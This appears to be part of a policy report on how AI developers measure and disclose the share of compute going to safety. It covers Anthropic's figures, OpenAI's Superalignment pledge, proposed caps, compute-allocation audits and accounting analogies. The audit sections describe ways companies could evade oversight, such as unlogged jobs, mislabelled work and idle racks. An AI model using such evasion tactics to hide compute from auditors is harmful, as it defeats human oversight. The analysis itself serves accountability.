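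Press reports turned the 12% into several different claims. In the Bloomberg report *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, Ghaffary wrote that 6% to 12% of Anthropic's computing resources went to "safety monitoring", depending on the type of research. "Computing resources" is too broad, because the figures cover research compute and exclude the chips that serve customers. "Safety monitoring" is too narrow, because monitoring is only one kind of safety work. The 6% was also the average, not the lowest share for any type of research as the range suggests, so if AI-driven research was at 12%, the rest must have been below 6%.

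EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026) reports instead that AI-driven research accounted for 12% of all research compute. That would measure how much research AI does, not how much of it is safety work. The Indian Express and Infobae describe the 12% as safety's share within AI-driven research, and Bloomberg's reference to types of research also fits their version better, so EconoTimes probably misread the figure.

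The two percentages imply different safety shares for the rest of the research, depending on how much compute AI-driven research used. If all research used 100 units of compute, safety used 6. If AI-driven research used *A* of those units, its safety work used 0.12*A*, which can't be more than 6, so *A* was at most 50.

| AI-driven research (units) | Safety within it | Safety in the other research | Safety's share of the other research |
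|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 1.4 | 4.6 | 5.2% |
| 30 | 3.6 | 2.4 | 3.4% |
| 50 | 6.0 | 0 | 0% |

Anthropic also reported that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, but that figure can't replace *A* because it is a share of the work rather than of the compute, and it covers August rather than a week in July.

Safety's higher share in AI-driven research doesn't necessarily mean that the agents prioritize safety more or were assigned more of it. Infobae reported Anthropic's caveat that safety research usually needs less compute than training very large models. If people led the largest training runs, those runs would lower safety's share of the compute used in human-led research, even if people and agents worked on the same number of safety projects.

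Large training runs also make a single week a poor guide to the year. Suppose safety research uses 6 units of computing power every week, and all research normally uses 100, including 50 for one large run. If the company lends those 50 units to customers after the run ends, safety's share of research rises from 6% to 12%. If it instead takes 50 units from customers to speed up the run, safety's share falls to 4%.

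### From research compute to all compute

Converting Anthropic's 6% to a share of all its compute requires knowing how much of that compute goes to research. Tom's Hardware estimated that at least $5.93 billion of the company's $8.95 billion computing bill for the first half of 2026 went to training, research and internal use, or about 66%. That gives

6% × 66% ≈ 4% of all compute.

The result is approximate because the 6% is a share of compute in one week of July, while the 66% is a share of spending over the previous six months. The 66% is also a lower limit. If free access to Claude cost nothing, the figure would be 73%, and safety's share would be about 4.4%. But the 66% includes employees' everyday use of Claude, which Anthropic may not have counted as AI research. If research without that use was only half of all compute, safety's share would be 3%.

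The 4% also leaves out any safety work that Anthropic counts as part of serving customers. Dean and Larsen give an illustration of what a full disclosure might look like, with invented figures:

| Use of compute | Share |
|---|---|
| Capabilities research | 64% |
| Serving customers | 19% |
| Idle | 7% |
| Non-capabilities research | 4% |
| Misuse classifiers | 4% |
| Customer traffic that the company later trains on | 2% |

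In this example, non-capabilities research is about 6% of all research and 4% of all compute, similar to the estimate for Anthropic. Counting the classifiers would double safety's share of compute to 8%. If Anthropic's classifiers used a similar amount, the 4% estimate would leave out half of its safety compute.

Dean and Larsen's example also contains a figure of 66%, which seems to be the 64% for capabilities research plus the 2% for customer traffic that the company later trains on. This figure is unrelated to Anthropic's research share. Multiplying it by 6% would give an answer that looks right but uses the wrong quantity, because the 66% excludes safety research and includes some customer traffic.

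### Money and people

Safety's share of total spending can be lower still, because companies spend money on much more than compute. Anthropic had revenue of $16.29 billion and an operating loss of $693 million in the first half of 2026, so its operating costs were about $17 billion. If safety took 6% of the $5.93 billion, it used about $360 million worth of compute, which is 4% of the computing bill but 2.1% of operating costs. The 2.1% omits the pay of safety staff, which Anthropic doesn't disclose, so the true share of costs must be higher.

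Counting pay can change safety's share of spending a lot, because safety research tends to use many people and few chips. Suppose a company spends $4 billion a year on research compute and $1 billion on 1,000 researchers, 100 of whom work on safety. If safety work uses $240 million of the compute and $100 million of the pay, it has 10% of the researchers, 6% of the compute and 6.8% of the total spending. If the company hired another 100 safety researchers at the same pay without adding chips for them, safety would have 18% of the researchers and 8.6% of the spending, but still 6% of the compute.

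Headcount is therefore a poor way to check a claim about compute. The 3% of employees that Glass.ai counted at four leading companies is lower than Anthropic's 6%, but both figures could be right. The 3% is a share of all employees, including sales staff and lawyers, and the companies may differ greatly from Anthropic.

Published accounts show little about safety spending. Anthropic's draft prospectus gave no figure for it, and the main expense lines in the public version don't list it separately. Safety research presumably falls under research and development, while the compute for misuse classifiers could be part of the cost of serving customers. Epoch AI divided spending at Anthropic, MiniMax and Z.ai into research compute, other compute, staff and everything else, but it couldn't separate Anthropic's staff costs, let alone the cost of its safety staff.

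### OpenAI's 20% promise

In July 2023 OpenAI announced the Superalignment team and promised to dedicate "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years" to aligning superintelligent AI. Many people remembered this as a promise of 20% of OpenAI's compute. The actual promise was much smaller, because it covered only 20% of the compute secured by July 2023, when OpenAI had far less than it would have later.

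Suppose OpenAI's compute was 100 units in the first year and then 200, 400 and 800, which makes 1,500 over the four years. The promise could have meant any of these:

| Reading | Units for safety | Share of the four-year total |
|---|---|---|
| 20% of the first year's compute, spread over four years | 20 | 1.3% |
| 20% of the first year's compute, every year | 80 | 5.3% |
| 20% of each year's compute | 300 | 20% |

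The choice between 20 and 80 depends on whether "compute" means calculations or chips. If OpenAI had set aside a fifth of one year's calculations, safety researchers would have had 20 units in total, whereas a fifth of its chips, kept for four years, would have given them 20 units a year, or 80 in total. Since a company secures chips or access to them, 80 seems the more natural reading. Even then, safety's share would have fallen from 20% in the first year to 2.5% in the fourth.

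"Secured" is also ambiguous. OpenAI could have meant only the chips it was already using, or also those it had under contract for later delivery. If its contracts in July 2023 had also covered the second year, a fifth of the secured compute would have been 60 of 300 units. OpenAI did not publish the base amount, so outsiders could not calculate how much compute it had promised.

Fortune reported in May 2024 that OpenAI had not kept its promise to give the team 20% of the compute it had secured by July 2023. About half a dozen people familiar with the team said that it never received anything close to that share, and that managers repeatedly turned down its requests for extra chips. They also said that nobody had told the team how to calculate the 20%. It might have meant 20% every year, 5% a year, or very little until the fourth year.

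Fortune's sources were anonymous, and some may have been unhappy about how the company treated the team. But Jan Leike, who had led the team with Ilya Sutskever, said publicly when he resigned that it had sometimes struggled to get compute, so it likely received much less than it expected. It is harder to prove that OpenAI had broken its promise by then. The team had existed for only about ten months, and the wording of the promise allowed OpenAI to provide most of the compute in the fourth year, which would have given it until July 2027. That would be a strange way to treat a problem OpenAI said it wanted to solve within four years.

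OpenAI then changed how it described both the work the promise covered and the total it was a share of. In the summer of 2024 Jason Kwon, its chief strategy officer, told US senators that the company had committed at least 20% of its computing resources to safety over several years and had always meant this to cover safety work across the whole company. Sam Altman made a similar statement in public.

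Leaving out "secured to date" made the promise bigger, because a share of the company's computing resources would grow with those resources, from 80 units to 300 in the example. But widening the work from superintelligence alignment to all safety made the promise easier to keep. In the 2023 announcement, OpenAI said it expected many teams to contribute, which supports Kwon on that point. However, it also described the new team's work as additional to its existing efforts to make current models safer and prevent misuse.

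That existing work could account for much of the 20%. If OpenAI already used 12% of its compute for refusal training, human feedback, misuse classifiers and monitoring, it would need only another 8% to reach 20% under the broad definition. Under the original definition, the full 20% would have to go to controlling superintelligent AI. Judging whether OpenAI kept its promise therefore requires choosing a definition of safety, as well as a base and a schedule.

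In 2026 OpenAI said it had moved 5% to 10% of its compute to safety. This gives the size of the shift but not safety's share before or after it. If safety had 3% of all compute before the move, it would have 8% to 13% afterwards. If it had 15%, it would have 20% to 25%. The people doing safety work would have up to about four times as much compute as before in the first case, but less than twice as much in the second.

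The shift can't show whether OpenAI has kept its 2023 promise either, but the example makes the two easy to compare. A shift of 5% to 10% in the fourth year would add 40 to 80 units. Even 40 units is more than the smallest reading of the promise requires over all four years, and 80 is as much as the middle reading requires. The largest reading requires 160 units in the fourth year alone, so the shift would provide at most half of that. These comparisons also assume that the shift lasts the whole year. A company could truthfully make the same announcement if it moved chips to safety for six weeks after an incident and then moved them back.

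### Proposals for a minimum share

Some people want rules requiring companies to devote a minimum share of their compute to safety. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggests, as one option, example minimums of 70% for serving outside users and 25% for what it calls transparent safety compute. That would leave at most 5% for everything else, including research into more capable models. Outside auditors with extensive access to the companies would check the allocation.

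Both minimums are shares of all compute, so 25% should be compared with the estimate of 4% for Anthropic, not the 6% of research. On that estimate, Anthropic would need about six times its present share to reach 25%. The amount of safety work a company would have to add also depends on the definition. The invented company with 1,000 units would have to add 120 units under the purpose rule, 160 under the effect rule and 185 under the team rule. Under the team rule, it could meet 65 of the 185 by moving existing work into its safety teams, without making its models any safer.

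A minimum share could also encourage waste. If safety research needs less compute than training large models, a company with too few useful safety experiments could meet the target by running the ones it has on more chips than they need. Auditors would see the required number of chips in use and might find it hard to object.

Larsen and Dean would limit capabilities research instead. They roughly estimate that a 15% cap from January 2027 would delay an "intelligence explosion", in which AI systems rapidly improve themselves, by a year. With a cap, nobody needs to decide whether the remaining work is really safety work, but there is no guarantee that the freed compute will go to safety work. In their example of a slower programme, capabilities research falls from 64% of compute to 19%. Most of the freed compute goes to customers, whose share rises from 19% to 51%, while non-capabilities research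 rises only from 4% to 11%.

A minimum or cap set only as a percentage does not limit the total. A company that uses 640 of its 1,000 units of compute for capabilities research would have to cut that to 150 under a 15% cap. If its compute then doubled every year, capabilities research could stay at 15% and still be back to 640 units after about two years. A regulator who wanted a lasting limit would have to set it in units of compute, or lower the percentage as companies' compute grew.

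The think tank IFP proposes that regulators identify which kinds of automated AI research are likely to pose severe risks and set thresholds for them, rather than fix a share in advance. A company that passed a threshold would have an incentive to move resources from that research to serving users or to making AI research safer. This avoids burdening companies before there is evidence of danger, but it depends on detecting the danger in time to move the resources. It still needs a definition of safety work, because a company that passed a threshold would have to show where the resources had gone.

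Anthropic has not adopted a minimum allocation for safety. EconoTimes reported that the company discussed reserving resources for safety and limiting the share available to AI research agents as examples of how allocation figures could help control the pace of development. Anthropic expects its figures to change if companies coordinate to slow down.

### What the law requires

None of the EU, California and New York rules described earlier requires a company to publish the share of its compute or money that goes to safety. The EU comes closest, because companies that sign the safety chapter of its Code of Practice agree to give the people who manage systemic risks appropriate resources, including staff, money and compute. But the code sets no minimum, so a company could comply with 2% or 20% if it could defend the amount as appropriate.

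US financial reporting rules require companies to report research and development expenses, but not how much of that research concerns safety. A new accounting standard will require listed companies to give more detail about their expenses, starting with financial years that begin after 15 December 2026. It divides expenses by type, such as employee pay and depreciation, so a safety researcher's salary will be part of the same total as any other researcher's.

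Dean and Larsen want companies to disclose allocation figures first in the safety frameworks that California's SB 53 requires from large developers, and later in financial reports or filings under a stricter law, so that companies face a penalty for false figures. SB 53 already prohibits materially false or misleading statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk, with fines of up to $1 million per violation. That is small compared with Anthropic's computing bill, which averaged roughly $50 million a day in the first half of 2026. False statements in a prospectus can expose a company to much larger claims from investors.

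A federal law could remove the California option. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, TheZvi discusses a leaked draft bill that Anthropic shared with Congress. He describes the draft as a variation on another proposal, the Frontier Act, and notes criticism that the draft would override significant parts of state law. It isn't clear that either text would require companies to disclose a safety share. If Congress overrode SB 53's framework requirement without replacing it, companies could still publish their allocation voluntarily, as Anthropic did in September, but they would choose how to define safety work, which total to compare it with and which week to report.

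## Compute-allocation reports and how they could be checked

Anthropic's figures for safety's share of its research compute covered one week, and outsiders could not check them. In *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, Lifland (2026) proposed on 10 November that AI companies regularly report how they divide their compute, for example among AI research, safety research and serving customers. Third-party auditors would verify the reports, ideally with government support. A week later, Dean and Larsen described how this could work in practice.

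Both proposals are meant to help slow AI development. Lifland argues that almost any rule for slowing it depends on knowing where the compute goes. A government that required approval for large training runs, for example, would have to make sure nobody was doing one on chips the auditors couldn't see. He says he has medium confidence in these arguments. The reports would also be useful to people who don't want a slowdown and only want to know what a company's safety percentage means.

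### From job records to percentages

Under Dean and Larsen's proposal, a company would log every job that runs on its chips. Each entry would give the GPU-hours, the type of chip, the time and the person or account responsible. For a research job, the log would also identify the code and data, any AI agent that started the job, and any further jobs or agents that the job started. These links matter because one request from a researcher can set off many jobs, and an auditor might not be able to tell what a job was for by looking at it alone.

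For customer traffic, the log would record the model, the amount of text and whether the company later trains on that text. It would normally include the text itself, but some customers' contracts forbid the company to keep it. An auditor could see how much compute those customers used but not what they used it for.

The company would then convert the hours on different chips into one unit, such as H100 hours, and use a mixture of AI and human reviewers to classify each workload. It would also estimate its idle capacity, including spare chips, chips that are out of service and new racks not yet in use. The result would be a breakdown like Dean and Larsen's invented example, with 64% for capabilities research, 19% for serving customers and 7% idle.

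They suggest publishing a report every two weeks. A training run that lasted two months would then affect about four of the year's 26 reports, so readers could see how unusual any one period was. Each report would explain the method, give the conversion rates, list any discrepancies the auditor couldn't resolve, and estimate the error.

It would also describe perhaps 30 non-capabilities projects, picked at random in proportion to the compute they used. If a tenth of the compute in this category really went to capabilities research, the chance that at least one of the 30 descriptions would cover some of it is

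1 − 0.9³⁰ ≈ 96%.

If only 2% were in the wrong category, the chance would be about 45%. Somebody would still have to recognise the misclassified project from its description, and the sample wouldn't cover research the company had recorded as customer traffic.

### Idle chips and conversion rates

The treatment of idle chips and the conversion rate can each change every percentage in the report. Suppose the company in the example does all its capabilities research on Google's TPU v7 chips and everything else on H100s. Epoch AI converts chips by comparing their peak speeds for 8-bit numbers, which makes one TPU v7 worth about 2.3 H100s. If the published shares use that rate, they would change as follows:

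| Use of compute | As published | Idle chips left out | Unused new racks added | TPU rate of 1.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capabilities research | 64% | 68.8% | 51.2% | 56.8% |
| Serving customers | 19% | 20.4% | 15.2% | 22.8% |
| Idle | 7% | – | 25.6% | 8.4% |
| Misuse classifiers | 4% | 4.3% | 3.2% | 4.8% |
| Non-capabilities research | 4% | 4.3% | 3.2% | 4.8% |
| Customer traffic later used for training | 2% | 2.2% | 1.6% | 2.4% |

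The new racks in the table increase the company's capacity by a quarter. If a rule limited capabilities research to 60% of all compute, the company could comply by taking delivery of the racks and leaving them switched off. Calculating the shares from active compute alone would prevent this, but the result would then depend more on which chips count as active. A company could reasonably count the chips it keeps ready for its busiest hours as serving customers. If it counted the whole idle 7% this way, the share for capabilities research would fall from 68.8% back to 64%.

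Idle chips don't affect the comparison between two active uses, so non-capabilities research is 5.9% of all research in each of the first three columns of figures. With the lower conversion rate it is 7.8%, because that rate reduces only the estimate of work done on TPUs.

A company could honestly use 1.7 if its own jobs ran only 1.7 times as fast on a TPU. The right rate also depends on the job. Nvidia's H200 has the same peak speed as the H100 but about 40% faster memory, which helps much more with generating text than with most training. Counting the two chips as equal would therefore understate the compute H200s provide to customers.

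Epoch AI uses the 16-bit speed for older chips with no 8-bit mode, which gives them half the weight they would get in a like-for-like comparison.

Publishing the conversion rates would help, but readers could recalculate the shares only if they also knew how many hours each use took on each type of chip. Otherwise, a company that changed its rate from 2.3 to 1.7 between two reports would appear to have cut capabilities research from 64% of its compute to 57%, even if it had used its chips in the same way.

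### Checking the work that auditors can see

Lifland says auditors have to check both that the compute they can see follows the claimed allocation and that the company has no other compute in use. A company could log every chip but give half the jobs the wrong label, or it could label every job correctly but leave out a data centre.

To check the labels, an auditor could pick jobs from the log, read their code and follow the links to related jobs. Deciding whether research is about safety or capabilities would take the most judgement. In August, AI Futures Project suggested a way to avoid that decision for compute that a company must spend on safety. The company would publish nearly all the code and results from that compute, and the auditor would mainly check that it had. A company that used the compute for capabilities research would pay the whole cost but share the benefit with its competitors.

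However, a company might keep its best code and methods out of its safety experiments to avoid publishing them, which would make the experiments less relevant to its real models. AI Futures Project therefore suggests allowing some exceptions and starting with a minimum of about 5% of compute.

Auditors would also have to check that customer traffic comes from outside customers and doesn't help the company train its next model. AI Futures Project's best guess is that companies should agree not to train on customer data or buy AI-generated data from others. It thinks staff interviews and whistleblower protection might be enough to verify the allocation if the penalties were harsh, but it would still prefer auditors with the access of a privileged employee.

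### Checking that no compute is missing

To find workloads missing from the log, an auditor has to start from a list of all the chips the company owns or rents. For example, 100,000 H100s provide 33.6 million GPU-hours in two weeks. If the log accounts for 31.2 million GPU-hours, the other 2.4 million, or about 7%, should be idle.

An unlogged job would look the same as idle time. If half of the 7% reported as idle in Dean and Larsen's example were capabilities research, that research would account for 67.5% of compute instead of 64%. An auditor therefore needs evidence of both how many chips there are and whether they were idle.

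Some of this evidence could come from other organisations, such as chipmakers, which know how many chips they have sold and to whom. Epoch AI already assigns chips to owners using chipmakers' disclosures, analysts' estimates and press reports, but it doesn't apply strict legal or financial criteria. An auditor with access to delivery records could be more exact.

But companies often use chips they don't own. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* points out that OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of their hardware and mostly rent it from cloud companies. Their rental invoices would therefore be more useful than purchase records. Erben and colleagues note that computing providers could potentially verify how much computing a developer uses without seeing its proprietary information, since a provider can count chips and hours without knowing what runs on them.

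Invoices are imperfect evidence of compute use. Under a take-or-pay contract, the bill shows how much capacity a developer had, not how much it used. Some suppliers also have their own interests in the developer they bill. Amazon and Google both invest in Anthropic, and Google also competes with it. Google DeepMind runs on chips that Google owns and also uses for other parts of its business, so an auditor would have to rely on Google's internal records to separate out DeepMind's use.

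Electricity use gives a rough check on the number of chips at a known site. Suppose each H100 accounts for 1.2 to 1.6 kilowatts, including its share of the cooling. The company's 100,000 chips should then draw 120 to 160 megawatts when they are all busy. If the site drew 180 megawatts, it would contain at least 12,000 undeclared chips. A reading of 160 megawatts would be consistent with the declared number, but it could also mean the site had a third more chips, each using 1.2 kilowatts. Electricity records are better for testing a claim that a whole building is idle, because unused chips draw much less power than busy ones.

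Outsiders can already make a rougher version of the completeness check. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) describes estimates of the compute that five large developers use for research and for running their models. The estimates draw on disclosures of power capacity, financial filings, analysts' figures and Epoch's own study of large data centres. If a company reported far less compute than such an estimate, an auditor would have good reason to ask why. A smaller gap would mean little, because the estimates have wide margins of error.

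The UN's *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) lists the amount and allocation of compute among the things that people could verify now or in the near future. The case is stronger for the amount, because chipmakers, cloud companies and electricity suppliers all keep records that bear on it, and only a few companies have very large amounts of compute. But those records don't show whether a chip was used to serve customers or to train a new model, so checking the allocation depends on access to the developer itself.

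### The claim of a 6% error

Dean and Larsen don't think the basic version of their method is robust enough to verify a slowdown, because companies would be under strong pressure to evade the limits. They argue that additional auditing measures could keep the error to about 6% even under significant pressure to evade. This estimate comes from their analysis of the method, not from a trial at an AI company. It assumes that companies would give auditors the access they need and that the measures would work against a company trying to evade them.

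If the 6% means six percentage points of a company's total compute, the error matters more when the reported share is small. A company that reported 64% for capabilities research might be using 70%, about a tenth more. Under a hypothetical rule that capped this research at 15%, a company that reported 15% might be using 21%, or 40% more than the rule allowed. A six-point error would also be larger than the 4% for non-capabilities research in the example. It would be slightly smaller than the effect of changing the TPU rate from 2.3 to 1.7, so auditors would need to settle the conversion rates before an estimate of the error would be useful.

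Dean and Larsen acknowledge that executives could still lie, or that employees could hide work from them. Staff could also drift towards whatever classification makes the figures look best, without intending to deceive. But Dean and Larsen expect a reporting requirement to prompt a lot of checking inside companies, because the chief executive and the board would want to be sure they weren't signing a false report. This seems likely if a false report could lead to serious penalties.

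### What METR could see and what it could publish

A recent assessment of Anthropic gives some idea of how much access a company might allow. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. It needed much of the same information that an audit of a compute report would.

METR worked with Anthropic's internal data for about 11 weeks, from mid-August to late October 2026. According to METR's summary, quoted in TheZvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the data included training compute in many areas, spending on running AI agents, test scores for unreleased models and staff surveys. METR also interviewed about 15 key employees. In a few cases, Anthropic withheld relevant information that it considered too sensitive.

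METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times as fast. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. Knowing only Anthropic's total spending on compute would not have been enough to rule out that explanation.

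Its access also let METR compare Anthropic's public statements with the company's private data. In August Anthropic had published a report on the risks from its models, and METR also read a private version. METR found that the public report understated how much the company's progress was speeding up, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models of mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's own early warning threshold.

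The public can't check most of the reasoning behind these conclusions. METR gave Anthropic a full report of about 100 pages, and their agreement let the company remove any non-public information before publication. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR kept the right to disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them. It said the public has to rely on its judgement more than it considers ideal.

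Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who leads much of its safety work, accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. He defended them by saying that the details of what was speeding up Anthropic's research were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster, which would increase the risks that worried METR. The second reason is serious even for people who don't care about Anthropic's profits. But it also suits Anthropic commercially, and outsiders can't judge how many of the redactions it justifies without reading what the company removed.

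A report of compute shares would reveal much less than METR's evidence, since it wouldn't explain how any of the research worked. Anthropic published its own safety share in September, so it evidently thought some of these figures were safe to release. Fortnightly reports could still help competitors. If capabilities research rose from 50% to 70% of a company's compute and stayed there for two months, a competitor that roughly knew the company's total could guess when a large training run had started and how big it was. Publishing the shares a few months late would make that guess less useful, although a regulator enforcing a limit would need the figures sooner.

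There are legal risks too. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* warns that companies that agree to slow down could face claims that they are competitors restricting output, and it lists trade secrets among the other risks they would have to manage. A company that publishes its compute shares on its own initiative is in a different legal position from companies that exchange detailed figures to coordinate a slowdown. Governments may need to write rules or exemptions before companies can safely exchange those figures.

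Confidentiality is a stronger reason to withhold the logs than the totals. Lifland considers public reports desirable but less essential than verification, so auditors could read the logs while the public saw only the shares and the auditors' opinion of them. METR's experience suggests such audits would take a lot of work. Its view of what might hold back Anthropic's progress changed several times as it received more detailed information, and it had access for 11 weeks, whereas each compute report would cover only two. Auditors could keep up with a fortnightly schedule only if they had permanent access and could check much of the log automatically.

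## What a disclosure standard must specify

Even an auditor with permanent access to a company's records can only check a figure against a definition of what it should include. Many published figures conflict because nobody stated that definition or because readers overlooked it. Without deciding which figure is best, a disclosure standard can fix much of this by requiring companies to state the same few facts about every figure they publish.

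### Eight fields

Each way in which two correct figures can differ gives one field of a template:

| Field | What to state | Confusion it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Stage of spending | Pledge, commitment, obligation, accrued expense or disbursement | Anthropic's SpaceX agreements of May 2026 were a commitment of about $44 billion but an obligation of about $3.75 billion |
| Activities included | The work counted, and the closest kinds of work left out | DeepSeek's $5.576 million for V3 covers the official training but not the experiments before it |
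| Reporting organisation | The companies whose accounts or chips the figure covers | A cloud company's purchase and a developer's rent can both pay for the same chip |
| Period | Start and end dates | Anthropic's $8.95 billion computing bill covers six months, and its $900.9 billion of contracts about nineteen years |
| Unit and conversion rates | The unit, and every rate used to reach it | One TPU v7 can count as 2.3 H100s or as 1.7 |
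| Estimation method and error | The method, its main inputs and a likely range | Assuming 50% utilisation instead of 31% raises the estimate for Apertus by about 60% |
| Denominator | The total behind any percentage | Safety took 6% of Anthropic's research compute but perhaps 4% of all its compute |
| Changes since the last report | The amount of each change, with new definitions kept apart from new plans | An accounting change cut Microsoft's 2026 investment forecast by $15 billion while its plans stayed the same |

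For the final training run of the invented programme, the disclosure could list an expense accrued in year one by the developer alone, excluding experiments and salaries. The figure could be in US dollars at contract prices, taken from invoices and accurate to 2%. The disclosure would include no percentage and would be marked as a first report.

DeepSeek explained what its figure left out, but many readers saw only the number. So a standard should also require companies to attach a short label, such as "V3, official training only, at rental prices", wherever they use a figure.

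Some fields matter much more than others. In the invented programme, the choice of denominator changes safety's share elevenfold, the stage of spending changes the programme's cost eightfold, and the activities included change the model's cost fourfold. Differences in measurement have the smallest effect, so a standard that covered only measurement would leave these larger discrepancies in place.

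### Estimates, itemised accounts and revision

Casper and colleagues, who proposed the broad rule for counting a model's compute, would also accept reasonable estimates in reports, require itemised accounts that an auditor can check, set separate thresholds for cost and compute, and have regulators revise the rules regularly.

A developer that generates training data with another company's model can only estimate the compute this took. The uncertainty matters more when the data accounts for a larger share of the total. Suppose a developer puts its total at 10²⁵ FLOP, including an estimated 5 × 10²³ for such data, and the true amount for the data could be anything from half to double the estimate. The total then lies between 9.75 × 10²⁴ and 1.05 × 10²⁵ FLOP. If the estimate were 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP instead, the total could be anywhere from 8 × 10²⁴ to 1.4 × 10²⁵. A rough estimate is reasonable for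 a small item, but a large one needs a range and the assumptions behind it.

Itemised accounts are probably the most useful of the four proposals. The hypothetical developer with different totals in the EU and California could report separate amounts for pre-training, reinforcement learning, generating data and training the teacher model. Anybody could then add the relevant amounts to get either legal total, or the larger total that includes the teacher.

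The disclosed items must be detailed enough for the rules that people want to apply. Erben and colleagues list the records a developer should be ready to give a regulator: chip specifications for each training phase, measured utilisation, training time, the model's architecture, and the estimation method and its assumptions. But their definition leaves out failed experiments, so a developer that kept only these records could not calculate the total that Casper and colleagues want.

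New York's 2025 bill illustrates the case for separate compute and cost thresholds. It would have covered only models that exceeded both 10²⁶ operations and $100 million in computing cost. This would have exempted a developer that used 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations on cheap chips for $80 million, and another that paid high rents and spent $150 million on 6 × 10²⁵ operations. If exceeding either threshold were enough, the law would cover both developers, but also more models that pose little danger.

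Regular revision suits thresholds better than definitions. Erben and colleagues suggest reviewing the EU's threshold twice a year, and at recent growth rates the largest training runs would double in size between reviews. Changing the counting rules that often would make each report hard to compare with the previous one. A regulator could change the rules less often and, each time, require one report under both the old and new rules.

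### Regulation G

US companies used to publish "pro forma" profits that left out costs of their choosing. Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in 2002 after accounting scandals at Enron and other companies, and the SEC adopted Regulation G the next year. According to Mayer Brown's *Non-GAAP Financial Measures* (2025), the regulation was meant to end misleading uses of these figures and make them easier to compare with figures prepared under US accounting rules (GAAP).

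Regulation G, reproduced in Deloitte's *PART 244 — REGULATION G*, requires a company that publishes its own version of a financial measure to also give the closest GAAP measure and a reconciliation between the two. The reconciliation must be numerical for past results. For forecasts, the company has to provide numbers only if it can do so without unreasonable effort. A related rule, in Deloitte's *Appendix F — Regulation S-K, Item 10(e)*, requires documents filed with the SEC to give the GAAP figure at least equal prominence.

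The SEC staff's *Non-GAAP Financial Measures* (2021) answers questions about these rules, and several of the answers would apply just as well to AI figures. Under this guidance, a company may not use the name of a standard line, such as "gross profit", for a figure it calculates differently. A measure can mislead if it removes unusual losses but keeps unusual gains, or if it replaces a period's expenses with the cash paid. A company that changes its adjustments must explain the change and may have to recalculate earlier figures. If it publishes a ratio based on its own measure, it must present the ratio based on the standard measure at least as prominently.

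Under a similar rule for safety spending, the invented company could still advertise that safety takes 10% of its research. If the standard denominator were all computing, the company would also have to publish the 6% figure next to that claim.

The staff also expect a reconciliation to start from the standard figure. This would help explain Anthropic's $895.4 billion contract total, whether or not Regulation G covers it. Starting from the six partners in the draft prospectus leaves $251.6 billion unexplained. Starting from the company's June figures for minimum purchases and leases, then adding the later contracts, leaves about $63 billion unexplained.

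Regulation G works because GAAP already provides a standard figure to reconcile to. Compute has no such figure, and Erben and colleagues note that no standardised method exists for measuring training compute across different architectures and ways of training. Regulation G also excludes operating statistics such as unit sales and employee numbers (Winston & Strawn, 2024), and GPU-hours and FLOP seem to belong in the same group. Anthropic could therefore go public and keep publishing the share of its research compute that goes to safety without reconciling it to anything.

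The exception for forecasts is also a problem, because so many AI figures describe the future. The SEC's staff expect a company that relies on the exception in a filing to identify the missing information and its probable significance. An AI standard could more simply require a company that pledges $1 billion to state how much of it is already under contract, since the company would know that amount.

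### Two figures for the same electricity

The Greenhouse Gas Protocol, a widely used set of rules for reporting emissions, addresses whose accounts a figure comes from by dividing a company's emissions into three scopes. Scope 1 covers sources the company owns or controls, scope 2 covers the electricity and heat it buys, and scope 3 covers everything else in its supply chain and in the use of its products. A power station's scope 1 emissions are part of its customers' scope 2. Adding the two would count the same emissions twice, just as adding a cloud company's spending on chips to a developer's rent for them would double count spending, but readers can see the overlap from the scope labels.

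Developers could report a model's compute in similar layers. The first would cover the developer's own training runs, the second the data generation and teacher models it paid for, and the third the training of models it received from others. SEA-LION's developers would report about 76,000 GPU-hours in the first layer and Meta's training of Llama in the third. People who disagree about whether Llama's training counts toward SEA-LION's total could then use the same report.

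For scope 2, the Protocol requires two figures. The location-based figure uses the average emissions of the local grid, and the market-based figure reflects the company's contracts for particular sources of power. A data centre that uses 100,000 megawatt-hours on a grid that emits 0.4 tonnes of carbon dioxide per megawatt-hour has a location-based figure of 40,000 tonnes. If wind power contracts cover three-quarters of its use, and the rest counts at the grid average, its market-based figure is 10,000 tonnes.

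Both figures are useful, but companies and campaigners have argued for years about whether to keep them. The GHG Protocol's *Detailed Summary of Survey Responses on Scope 2 Guidance* (2023) reports that some respondents wanted to keep both with changes, and others wanted to require only one. According to the GHG Protocol, the revision released for consultation in October 2025 kept both but would have required companies using the market-based method to match their clean power to their consumption hour by hour. Trellis reported worries about the work this would create for administrators and auditors. The Protocol's chief executive, Tim Mohin, said that the largest group of respondents wanted a more rigorous standard but that opinions differed on what it should be.

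In July 2026 the GHG Protocol (2026) announced that it would revise the draft and consider offering several reporting approaches. It is also merging its corporate standards with those of the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), and plans a consultation in the second quarter of 2027 and publication at the end of 2028. In the meantime, companies can report physical emissions, contract-based emissions and the effects of their climate projects separately, without subtracting one from another.

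The advice against netting also applies well to AI. A developer shouldn't subtract safety work from its training compute, or a supplier's investment from the amount it owes that supplier. It can report each figure on its own line and leave any subtraction to the reader. The same timetable, however, would be too slow for AI. Five years will have passed between the survey summary and the planned standard, and training runs that grew fourfold a year would become about a thousand times larger in that time.

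### Tracing aid money

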